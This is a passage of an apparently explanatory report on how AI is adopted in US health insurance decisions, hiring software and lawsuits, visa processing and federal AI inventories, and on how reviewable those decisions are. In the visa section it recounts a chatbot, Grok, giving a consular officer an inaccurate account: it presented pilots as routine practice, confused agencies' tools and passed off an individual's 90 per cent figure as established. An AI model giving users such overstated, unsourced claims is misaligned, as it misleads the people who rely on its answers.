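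In *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules* (Hilton, 2025), Michael Humphreys, then Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, acknowledged that the time between the surveys was skewing the numbers. The report on car insurers came out within weeks of ChatGPT's release, while health insurers answered about two years later, so the health insurers' four-point lead means very little. The lower figures for home and life insurers are harder to dismiss, because those reports came out after the one on car insurers, when companies had had more time to adopt AI.

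The health survey also defined AI broadly. It counted generalised linear models but not scorecards or tables of points. Generalised linear models are statistical formulas that insurers have used for decades, for instance to relate a driver's age to her chance of an accident. A lender with a traditional scorecard would not have counted as an AI user, so the 84 per cent can't be compared directly with figures for credit.

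Across the four types of insurer, AI adoption is, if anything, higher where decisions are more open to review. Health insurers owe the most explanation when they refuse something, and regulators usually see car and home rates. Life insurers' prices generally get less review, yet life insurers reported the least interest in AI. Differences in their data may explain this better. A car insurer handles huge numbers of similar accidents and knows within a year which of its drivers crashed, whereas a life insurer may wait decades to find out whether it priced a policy correctly.

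When health insurers that did not use AI were asked why, eight said they had no compelling business reason to, and only three were waiting for guidance from regulators. Rules don't seem to be the main obstacle for these insurers.

### Approvals by software, refusals by people

The health survey also asked the 81 companies that used or planned to use AI where they had it in production, meaning in actual use:

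| Function | Insurers with AI in production | Share of all 93 surveyed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Utilisation management (checking that care is necessary and suitable) | 42 | 45% |
| Claims decisions | 31 | 33% |
| Pricing and plan design | 22 | 24% |
| Prior authorisation | 18 | 19% |

NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) gives much higher figures, such as 70% for utilisation management and 29% for prior authorisation. These match the counts only if one excludes insurers that had no plans to use AI for that function.

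AI adoption is higher in claims decisions than in pricing, which is the opposite of what the claim about unexplained decisions predicts. However, American health insurers have unusually little freedom over prices. For individuals and small employers, federal law lets them vary the price of a plan only by age, location, family size and tobacco use. This leaves little for a model to do, so the low figure for pricing is weak evidence for or against the claim.

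Of the 76 companies that sell insurance to individuals, 52 used, planned to use or were exploring AI to approve prior authorisation requests, and only nine to deny them. Twenty-nine had a system in production for approvals, and four had one for denials. The 29 doesn't match the 18 in the table, so some insurers must have read the two questions differently. The survey's summary counts all nine companies in the 12 per cent that "use" AI for denials, although five of them were only doing research.

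One insurer said its model either approves a request or sends it to a person for normal review. This fits the cost model, since an approval needs no explanation and nobody appeals it. The law also matters, since Medicare rules, for example, require a qualified clinician to review a private plan's refusal on medical grounds. This is the best evidence in insurance that safeguards slow automation, though they seem to slow it only for refusals.

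Software that can only approve requests or pass them to a doctor may still influence refusals. Suppose it approves 85 requests out of 100 and sends 15 to a doctor. She knows that each of the 15 failed to get automatic approval, and she may take that as a sign that it should be refused. If she refuses ten of them, the insurer can truthfully say that AI refused nobody. A simple test would be to add to her queue some requests that the software would have approved. If she refused many of those too, she would be responding partly to the queue and not only to the medical records.

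### Denials and appeals in Medicare Advantage

The best figures on refusals come from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Members can choose Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the cover. Almost all Medicare Advantage members need prior authorisation for some services, typically expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy.

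The health research organisation KFF analysed insurers' reports to the government in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). It found that insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorisation requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million, or 7.7 per cent, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, or roughly 470,000, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals, or roughly 380,000, succeeded at least partly. About 3.6 million denials went unchallenged.

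Doctors often decide not to appeal an insurer's denial. In a survey by the American Medical Association, only 20 per cent said they always appealed. Carroll (2025), in a presentation for the association, reports that doctors don't appeal because they expect to lose, lack the resources or have a patient who needs care urgently.

A successful appeal doesn't prove that the first decision was careless, because the doctor may have left out a document and supplied it later. Appealed cases are also not a fair sample of denials. The health department's inspector general avoided this second problem by sampling denials whether or not anyone had appealed. Undark's *Will AI Fix Prior Authorization — or Make It Worse?* says the inspector general reported in 2022 that more than one denial in ten was for care that apparently met Medicare's coverage rules. The article adds that federal reports issued in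 June 2026 showed Medicare Advantage plans sometimes refusing admission to skilled nursing and rehabilitation facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital.

In August 2026 KFF published figures for 2025, which insurers now have to post on their own websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers only the largest companies:

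| Market | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) | 14% | 47% |
| Federal marketplace plans (for individuals) | 18% | 43% |

Medicare Advantage's reported denial rates of 7.7 per cent one year and 12 per cent the next are not directly comparable. The 12 per cent figure covers only six insurers and leaves out urgent requests. KFF also weighted it by the number of members, not the number of requests, which makes a large difference. In 2024 UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and denied 12.8 per cent, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2 per cent. If the two had equal membership, they would together have denied about 6.4 per cent of requests, but an average weighted by membership would be 8.5 per cent.

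In Medicare Advantage, unlike the other two markets, a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its own denial. The inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look more carefully at the first appeal, which may help explain why they overturn more denials. That seems plausible, and if so, a high reversal rate would partly reflect good review.

None of these figures shows which denials involved AI. Insurers don't have to report whether software recommended a refusal, or even which services they refused most often. KFF thinks the short response times, typically about a day, probably reflect AI and other technology to some extent, but a fast response doesn't show whether a person or software made the decision.

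### The UnitedHealth and Cigna lawsuits

Patients have had to go to court to learn more about how insurers decide claims. In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that the company used the software's estimates to stop paying for nursing care that doctors considered necessary.

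The suit followed an investigation by STAT, a health news site. As Hilton recounts, STAT said internal documents showed managers telling clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. Applied to a single 20-day stay, that would allow a difference of less than five hours. A nurse held to that target would have almost no room to disagree with the software, even if she formally made the decision. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide and is not used to make coverage decisions.

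The families also alleged that the software had a 90 per cent error rate, but that figure was the share of decisions reversed on appeal, and few patients appealed.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the allegations against UnitedHealth but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth's policy documents had promised customers that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, so customers could sue if no human had signed off.

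Cigna's PxDx system compares a patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments the insurer accepts for it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used the system to refuse more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients sued in California that July, arguing that state law and their insurance plans entitled them to a proper medical review.

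Cigna replies that PxDx is simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common procedures. It also points out that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care, though they can leave a patient with the bill. Matching codes against a list may well not be AI, but the complaint is about 1.2-second reviews, which would be inadequate with or without AI.

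In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the Cigna case go ahead. The two courts' rulings decided only which allegations the patients could pursue, not whether the company had wrongly refused anyone's claim.

### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has required prior authorisation for only a few services. In January 2026 it began testing AI-assisted prior authorisation for 13 more in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, is due to run until December 2031.

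The government had reasons to look harder at these services. Medicare's spending on one of them, skin substitutes for chronic wounds, had risen by nearly 700 per cent in two years. A federal advisory commission had flagged another, an operation on broken vertebrae called kyphoplasty, as overused. According to KFF, an earlier prior authorisation scheme for non-emergency ambulances saved Medicare about $650 million over four years.

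*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes how WISeR works. A doctor's staff upload medical records to a private contractor's website. The contractor's AI checks the records against Medicare's criteria and quickly approves requests that meet them. The head of Humata Health, the contractor for Oklahoma, says there is an "immediate yes" in 88 per cent of cases where the clinical data support approval. A qualified clinician must review every denial, and the contractor is supposed to answer within 72 hours. Doctors can appeal denials.

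#### How contractors earn money

The contractors receive a share of "averted expenditures", the money that Medicare doesn't spend because they refused a request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for records about the programme in March 2026 and has released about 1,000 pages. EFF says the records confirm that Medicare pays contractors for denials unless the denials are overturned on appeal. Medicare also adjusts the payments using a quality score, which covers accuracy and speed, but a low score reduces them by only 5 to 10 per cent.

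An invented example shows how weak those checks are. Suppose a contractor earns $500 for refusing a $5,000 procedure. With the worst quality score, it still gets $450. In 2022, patients or doctors appealed 6.4 per cent of prior authorisation denials in traditional Medicare and won 28.7 per cent of those appeals, so fewer than 2 per cent of denials were reversed. At those rates, the contractor would keep about $442 of the $450 on average. Even at Medicare Advantage's much higher rates, it would keep about $408. Losing the contract would be a far bigger threat than either penalty.

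#### What the records show

Two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. That is a lot for traditional Medicare, whose existing prior authorisation schemes denied about 144,000 requests in the whole of fiscal 2024. One of the contractors, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, made it submit a plan to correct its performance. CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, so a high denial rate doesn't prove that the denials were wrong.

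The delays are harder to defend. Contractors missed the 72-hour limit for a significant number of requests, and one went unanswered for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. Tahir describes a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road to get a spinal injection that he had received every quarter for years. Delays can also cost Medicare money. A New Jersey patient went to hospital for more expensive care before the approval for her back procedure arrived.

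About a month before the launch, Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software lacked some functions and had not been fully tested. CMS didn't postpone the start, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. This was the safest choice for patients, but the programme would do nothing about waste in the meantime. Some features were still unfinished in April.

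Several doctors suspect that AI caused mistakes in denials. A radiologist in Tulsa recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the contractor denied the operation, citing numbness. In Arizona, a denial referred to the middle of the back, though the patient needed an injection in the neck. Humata's chief executive says he hasn't heard of any AI hallucinations. Human review failed in both cases, because a clinician was supposed to check each denial against the file. These cases don't show that AI was responsible, since a tired person could have made either mistake.

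#### The agency's answer

CMS says that clinicians review all denials and that quality scores protect patients against improper ones. Abe Sutton, who heads the CMS centre in charge of the test, told Tahir that the test "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care". He said that contractors were clearing a backlog of payments and that the agency would use doctors' feedback to help doctors understand the process. Understanding the process doesn't really help a doctor who thinks the contractor misread the file.

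The records include a 2025 planning document that discusses possibly adding urgent services, such as air ambulances and cancer treatment, in later years. Sutton said in June that CMS was not considering any changes to the list.

WISeR doesn't fit the claim about unexplained decisions very well. Medicare had not previously required advance approval for these services, so the AI did not replace officials who refused treatment without giving reasons. It made refusals possible on a scale that would otherwise have needed many more staff. Patients and their doctors can learn the reasons for a refusal and can appeal it, but outsiders still know little about the AI systems, and what they know about the contracts has come largely from a lawsuit.

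CMS could find out fairly easily whether the test is working by comparing patients in the six states with similar patients elsewhere. It could count emergency visits and hospital stays as well as the procedures it avoided paying for. The inspector general could also repeat the 2022 review on a sample of WISeR denials and record what the software recommended for each.

### How regulators check insurers' AI

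State regulators supervise most private insurance. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a bulletin reminding insurers that decisions made with AI must follow existing insurance law, and more than half the states have since adopted it or something similar. Peter Kochenburger, a visiting law professor, complained at a 2025 meeting that consumers still had no specific new rights.

Regulators then designed a questionnaire to find out what insurers do with AI. NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) says it should help them judge whether insurers manage the risks properly. It has four parts, which cover:

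- how many AI systems the insurer uses, and for what
- who is responsible for them and how the insurer tests them
- details of the high-risk systems
- the data that the systems use.

Twelve states began the NAIC's AI evaluation pilot in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some used the pilot's questionnaire in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it out separately. Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups had heavily criticised the project before it started.

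The results so far are mostly about the questionnaire. According to a July update from NAIC (2026), some states had not yet sent any questions to insurers, and the drafters needed to tighten several definitions. The fifth draft, in meeting papers from NAIC (2026) dated 31 August, clarified terms such as "direct consumer impact" and gave generalised linear models their own columns. The regulators planned two rounds of public comment before considering a final version in November. Insurers' answers are confidential, so customers might learn nothing about their own insurer even if the pilot succeeds.

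Like the Census survey, the first part of the questionnaire counts AI systems and models, not decisions. The second part asks insurers to discuss whether a person is involved, whether the volume is high, how they find errors and whether they cut staff. These are good questions, but an insurer can answer them in a few reassuring paragraphs.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, told the regulators in August that the most consistent answer he gets about AI governance is that a human is in the loop. He mostly hears this in conversation and has seen little documentation. He suggested that a company should be able to show a case in which a person challenged the AI's result, changed it or stopped the process. A large insurer could probably find one such case easily, so it would be better to ask how often this happens, separately for approvals and refusals.

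Responsibility is also spread across companies. Of the 78 health insurers that used AI, 12 relied on systems developed by someone else and 43 built their own with outside components. Regulators have proposed a registry of the outside models and data that insurers use in underwriting and pricing. According to Alston Privacy, the registry would not be a licensing scheme or relieve insurers of their duty to check their suppliers.

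Some states are acting on their own. California has asked insurers about their use of AI and planned a public workshop (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). A Connecticut proposal would go further, requiring ongoing tests of AI in underwriting and claims and a way to halt unauthorised actions by AI (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 2026). Test results would be more useful to a regulator than an insurer's description of its own controls, particularly for pricing, where no customer appeals reveal mistakes.

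## Hiring

US employers can reject an applicant without giving a reason or hearing an appeal, and many never reply. If that freedom encourages employers to adopt AI, its use in hiring should be widespread. Many large employers use AI to sort applicants, but filings in a lawsuit suggest that many others have the software but leave its AI features off.

### How software sorts applicants

More than 11,500 organisations use software from Workday, a California company. Employers who subscribe to its system for processing job applications can switch on a feature called Candidate Skills Match. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the feature identifies the skills in the job posting and in the application, then gives the employer a grade for how well they match, such as "strong", "good", "fair" or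 "low". A competitor, Eightfold, scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". It also sells an AI interviewer that can conduct first-round interviews in place of recruiters.

Software that only ranks job applicants can still determine who gets rejected. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the software ranks them. A recruiter reads from the top, has enough people to interview after 60 applications, and stops. The other 340 applicants get a form rejection. The employer can truthfully say that a person chose whom to interview, although nobody read most of the applications.

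Candidate Skills Match would be fairly easy to explain because it compares two lists of skills. An employer could presumably tell each applicant which skills the software had failed to find. This would cost very little and would expose some obvious mistakes, such as a nurse's qualification listed under an unfamiliar name. A lender would have to send a similar explanation, but an employer doesn't have to, so the applicant learns nothing from the system.

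### How many employers screen people out

Numerous surveys have found that more than 80 per cent of US employers use AI in hiring, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, but those surveys probably asked mostly large companies. Only about a quarter of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI for anything, so the 80 per cent figure can't be right for employers in general.

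In their suit against Eightfold, *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Kistler and Bhaumik say that nearly two-thirds of companies with more than 5,000 staff use AI to screen out applicants who seem unqualified, and that 38 per cent use it to match and rank applicants. But their source is a New York Times article from March 2023.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports a more recent count, which Workday gave in its defence against a discrimination suit. The applicants suing Workday described their experiences with about 600 employers. All of these employers could reject people without explanation, but Workday says that 112 of them, less than a fifth, had switched on at least one of the disputed AI features.

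Workday has an interest in making the number look small, some of the 500 may rank applicants with another company's tool, and people who join a lawsuit don't apply to a random sample of employers. Still, the rate is far lower than for credit card scoring, which is some evidence against the claim.

Fear of discrimination suits may be discouraging employers from using AI in hiring. These suits are the main form of outside review that private employers face. In experiments, managers saw more risk in using AI in human resources than in finance.

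### Too many applications to read

AI screening is usually explained by the volume of applications. *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), an article by the law firm ZwillGen, links employers' use of automated tools to the "flood of applications" that arrives when people can apply with one click. Applicants can now also have a chatbot write the application.

According to the plaintiffs in the Workday case, who cite a Workday witness, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting system in 2024, and employers made more than 27 million offers (Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026)). That is about 13 applications per offer. Spending one minute on each application would require about 3,400 full-time staff across all these employers, which averages less than one person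 per employer even if only a third of Workday's customers use the recruiting system.

For many employers, AI screening probably saves money on work that people could still do. The average employer could have someone at least glance at every application, whereas a social network could never have people check every post. A well-known company with 2,000 applications for one vacancy does have a problem, because reading a CV properly takes more than a minute.

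Applicants' use of AI also came too late to explain how this began, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, less than four months before the article with the two-thirds figure. AI-written applications may well explain some of the growth since then, and employers' freedom not to explain their decisions may have shaped how they responded. An employer with too many applications can stop reading them, while a lender still has to find a specific reason for each refusal.

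Workday could help show whether employers adopt AI because they have many applicants or because they don't have to explain rejections. If volume drives adoption, the employers with the most applicants per vacancy should have switched on the AI first. Researchers could test the effect of a duty to explain at unionised companies where the union contract lets employees challenge a refused promotion. If the duty matters, these companies should use AI ranking more for outside applicants than for their own staff, even when similar numbers apply.

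### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

Mobley's rejections are weaker evidence than they seem. A simple rule, such as a required licence, can reject someone in a second without any AI. At a rate of one offer per 13 applications, an average applicant would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. But if Mobley applied for jobs where only 2 per cent of applicants get an offer, his chance would be 13 per cent.

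The main legal question is whether a software supplier can be liable for discrimination in hiring. Workday says it is a vendor "that made none of the decisions" in dispute, and that its customers choose which features to use and whom to reject. Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed because Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. She later added that participation covers more than automatic rejection, so Workday can't defeat the claim just by showing that an employer is always involved.

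Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. The case is now about disparate impact, the kind of claim that federal credit law no longer allows. In May 2025 she let Mobley's lawyers notify other applicants over 40, and more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In June 2026 she ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday even when the applicant and the job are outside California. She also allowed a claim that the software penalises signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment history, to proceed. In July she refused to let Workday appeal before the end of the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

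The plaintiffs asked in September to bring their claims as a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to split the age group into individual cases. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

Much of what the public knows about Workday's system comes from this case, including the grades, the number of applications and the number of employers. But in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data private, because its lawyers had curated the data and the tests were for legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, advise other companies to put their lawyers in charge of bias tests too. That is sensible advice for a company, but it means the company can advertise that it tests for bias, as Workday did in a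 fact sheet, and never show anyone the results.

The magistrate also found that Workday did not control its customers' data about applicants, so it did not have to hand it over. But some of the employers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The German woman who was refused a loan had the same problem when the bank and the credit agency each had only part of the explanation.

To stay in the age-discrimination group, people have to show that Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of them. It may be right, but applicants can hardly be expected to have that evidence. Workday itself says that people reported rejection or silence whether the employer had the AI features on or off. Workday uses this to argue against the plaintiffs, but it also shows how little applicants can tell about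 whether AI was used on them.

### The Eightfold suit

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in January 2026, arguing that its scores for job applicants are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lets people see and dispute their credit files. They don't have to prove that the scores are biased to make this claim.

The Act covers more than its name suggests. It applies to information about someone's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" that an agency assembles or evaluates for others to use in decisions about credit, insurance or employment. The debate in Congress included a warning that people could be reduced to "impersonal 'blips'" in a machine and become unemployable.

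The complaint alleges that Eightfold gathers data from social media, career sites and people's online activity, and quotes the company's claim to draw on the profiles of more than a billion people. Eightfold allegedly labels applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone reads their applications, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The National Law Review reports that Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform uses data that candidates intentionally share or customers provide.

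Much may depend on where the data comes from. Eightfold looks like a company that sells employers a tool if it only compares a CV with a job advert, but much more like a background-check agency if it adds facts from elsewhere. Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026, arguing that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses people's information for employers' internal use (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). That motion is the latest reported step in the case, which is now in federal court.

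The Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a class of a million applicants could claim between $100 million and $1 billion. A win would also give applicants rights closer to those of borrowers, letting them find out that software had scored them and correct a wrong job title. Disputing the score itself would be harder, because it is a prediction, and an applicant who never got the job can't show that she would have done it well.

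### New York's audits and Colorado's reviews

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which applies to employers whose software substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring. They must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the software in advance. The audit compares groups by sex and race. For example, if the software selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, doesn't require audits to cover age or disability, and gives rejected applicants no right to reasons or an appeal.

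Few employers seem to have done even this much. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software, so one that posts nothing may have no such software, may think the law doesn't apply, or may be ignoring the law.

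*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that fines can reach $1,500 per violation. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible for finding violations. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found 17 possible ones at the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints about hiring software in about two years. Relying on complaints makes little sense when applicants don't know what to complain about. Experts told Reuters that this ignorance may also explain why there have been so few lawsuits.

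A new Colorado law will give people, including job applicants, a human review on request from January 2027. The state's original AI law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, and the US Justice Department joined the suit. On 27 April a federal judge suspended enforcement, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*. The legislature then replaced the law. The new law should change more in hiring than in credit, since most rejected job applicants now get no explanation.

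Reviews of rejections are also harder to arrange in hiring than in lending. A bank can reverse a rejection by making one more loan, but an employer may already have filled the job. The review would have to take place before the employer makes an offer, and an applicant who succeeded would usually get an interview rather than a job.

No reversal rate exists for hiring because almost no hiring decisions have been open to reversal. Colorado could produce the first by counting how often reviewers move rejected applicants on to an interview. But if a recruiter stopped reading after 60 of 400 applications, her employer might say that the software had no real effect on her decision, and the other 340 applicants would never learn that they could ask for a review.

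## Visas, policing and national security

American courts rarely review a consular officer's refusal of a visa, so a rejected visa applicant usually has less recourse than a rejected job applicant, who can sue for discrimination. Police and immigration investigators keep their files confidential, and the people in those files may never learn that anyone made a decision about them. Intelligence agencies classify most of what they do. If AI spreads fastest where institutions don't explain their decisions, these agencies should be well ahead of those that pay benefits or treat veterans in adopting it.

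There is no public evidence that AI decides visas. The federal agency that reports the most high-stakes uses of AI is the Department of Veterans Affairs, not a law enforcement or intelligence agency. But the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have been adding uses quickly, and the most secretive agencies don't have to report theirs.

### Visa refusals

Under a doctrine called consular nonreviewability, an applicant outside the United States generally can't challenge a visa refusal in a US court. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026) gives two exceptions, for refusals that Congress has expressly made reviewable and for refusals that burden a US citizen's constitutional rights. In the second case, the officer still needs only "a facially legitimate and bona fide reason". The Supreme Court made that exception less useful in 2024,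 when it held in *Department of State v. Muñoz* that a citizen has no fundamental right to have her foreign husband admitted to the country.

The State Department tells unsuccessful visa applicants which section of the law the officer relied on. It has no uniform appeals process, but its policy is for a supervisor to review refusals of immigrant visas, and applicants can generally apply again.

A visa refusal can cite a legal ground without giving the evidence for it. *Consular Nonreviewability After Department of State v. Muñoz*, by Stuebner, describes the case of Edvin Colindres Juarez, a Guatemalan who had lived in the US since he was 14 and had an American wife. In 2019 he went to Guatemala for a visa interview. He had a clean criminal record, but after almost a year an officer refused him because there was "reason to believe" he belonged to a criminal organisation. The embassy gave no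 evidence, and the courts dismissed the couple's challenge. Nothing suggests that software flagged him, but if it had, he would have had no way to find out.

Stuebner wants Congress to require consular officers to give factual and timely explanations. Officers can see hundreds of applicants in a day, for a few minutes each, so this would add a lot of work. It would also tempt them to have a chatbot write the explanations.

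### AI in visa work

In principle, visa decisions seem well suited to automation. Ian Hopper, a consular officer who retired in 2025, points out in the Foreign Service Journal that an interview for a temporary visa has only a few possible outcomes. The State Department holds millions of past applications, and follow-up studies show how earlier visa holders behaved. Because there are so many cases and the decisions get almost no review, the cost model would predict a rapid switch to AI.

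According to the law firm Fennemore's *The New Reality of Consular Visa Processing* (2026), there is no public evidence that an autonomous AI system approves or denies visas. The known or reported tools perform tasks such as translating, summarising and flagging information, often before an officer looks at the case. Applicants may not learn what a tool flagged.

The US State Department's most widely used AI tool is a chatbot called StateChat. EB-5 Insights' *The US Government's Expanding Use of AI in Immigration Adjudications* (2025) describes how it helps consular staff interpret internal policy, draft messages and analyse diplomatic cables. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal technology projects, says the department's chat tool reached 62,000 employees in two years. That is very fast adoption, but the tool is mainly a research and writing aid. It could still affect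 a visa decision if it misstated a rule and the officer believed it.

The State Department labelled only three of its AI uses "high-impact" in the 2025 federal inventory. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* shows that one helps decide which documents to declassify, one works with health records, and one is a pilot that translates visa interviews.

Much of what people hear about AI in visa work is rumour. Hopper asked three chatbots whether AI could replace consular officers. Grok told him that consular sections already used AI to spot fake documents and to check applicants against every public record in the world within seconds. It also cited a model that predicted visa decisions with 90 per cent accuracy. When he pressed it for sources, he found that it had described pilots and future plans as routine practice, mixed up ICE's tools with the State Department's,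 and taken the 90 per cent figure from a man in Pakistan writing about his own model.

On the public evidence, visas are therefore a fairly strong case against the claim. One reason is that federal law gives the decision to consular officers. Hopper's explanation is that every visa decision is a national security decision with no room for error. This seems to reflect a fear of admitting the wrong person, since an officer faces few consequences for a wrongful refusal. Health insurers, who must defend their refusals, mostly use AI to approve requests. If the State Department ever automates visa decisions, it may well do the opposite and start with refusals, or with warnings that lead officers to refuse.

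### Counting the government's AI

The closest thing to a count of AI uses in the US government is an annual inventory collected by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses, 105 per cent more than the 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69 per cent. That implies a 2024 total of about 2,140, so the 105 per cent figure probably relies on an early, incomplete count for 2024.

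Part of the growth comes from a change in what was counted. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research and development. Without NASA, the rise would be about 50 per cent. Most of the listed uses were not in full operation. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, built from OMB's data file, counts 1,040 deployed uses, 1,479 not yet deployed, 440 pilots and 314 retired uses.

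OMB's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, calls an AI use high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. The Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to test these systems before deployment, assess their effects, arrange an independent review and monitor them afterwards. Agencies must also train the staff who use them, provide human oversight, take feedback and offer appeals "when appropriate". Agencies applied the label to 445 uses:

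| Agency | AI uses reported | High-impact | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Social Security | 33 | 9 | 27% |
| State | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |

Veterans Affairs reported almost half of the high-impact uses, although it has to explain refusals of benefits and let veterans appeal. Justice and Homeland Security, which do most federal law enforcement, together reported 169. This seems to count against the claim, but many of Veterans Affairs' uses are medical. A tool that summarises medical records can endanger a patient's health without being involved in any decision to refuse benefits. Across the government, agencies listed 285 uses in law enforcement and 56 in benefits processing. That comparison supports the claim, although a single benefits system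 could handle more cases than dozens of investigative tools.

The high-impact label also depends on how cautious an agency is. Even Veterans Affairs did not apply it to two chatbots that staff use to draft clinical notes, though it did so for a purpose-built tool that does similar work. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that the department had no way to identify AI-written notes afterwards, which made it hard to investigate mistakes or see patterns in them. The department began to improve its safety reporting after an early warning from the inspector general in January 2026, and has since accepted the inspector general's recommendations, one of them only in principle.

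Law enforcement agencies have inspectors too. According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department had initially left 66 uses of AI out of its reporting, including ICE's facial recognition. But people in an ICE database are much less able to protect themselves than veterans are, because a veteran knows when her claim fails and can appeal, while a person in the database may not know she is there.

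The growth figures better support the claim that secrecy encourages AI adoption. Veterans Affairs went from 229 AI uses to 367, up 60 per cent, though MeriTalk notes that it had retired 72 of the 367. The Justice Department's total rose by 31 per cent, while the FBI, which is part of the department, went from 19 uses to 50, according to Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up*. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that ICE added 25 uses between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly doubling its total. The FBI and ICE both started from low numbers, and ICE was also hiring rapidly, so a bigger workload may explain its growth just as well as secrecy does.

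### Tools that only supply leads

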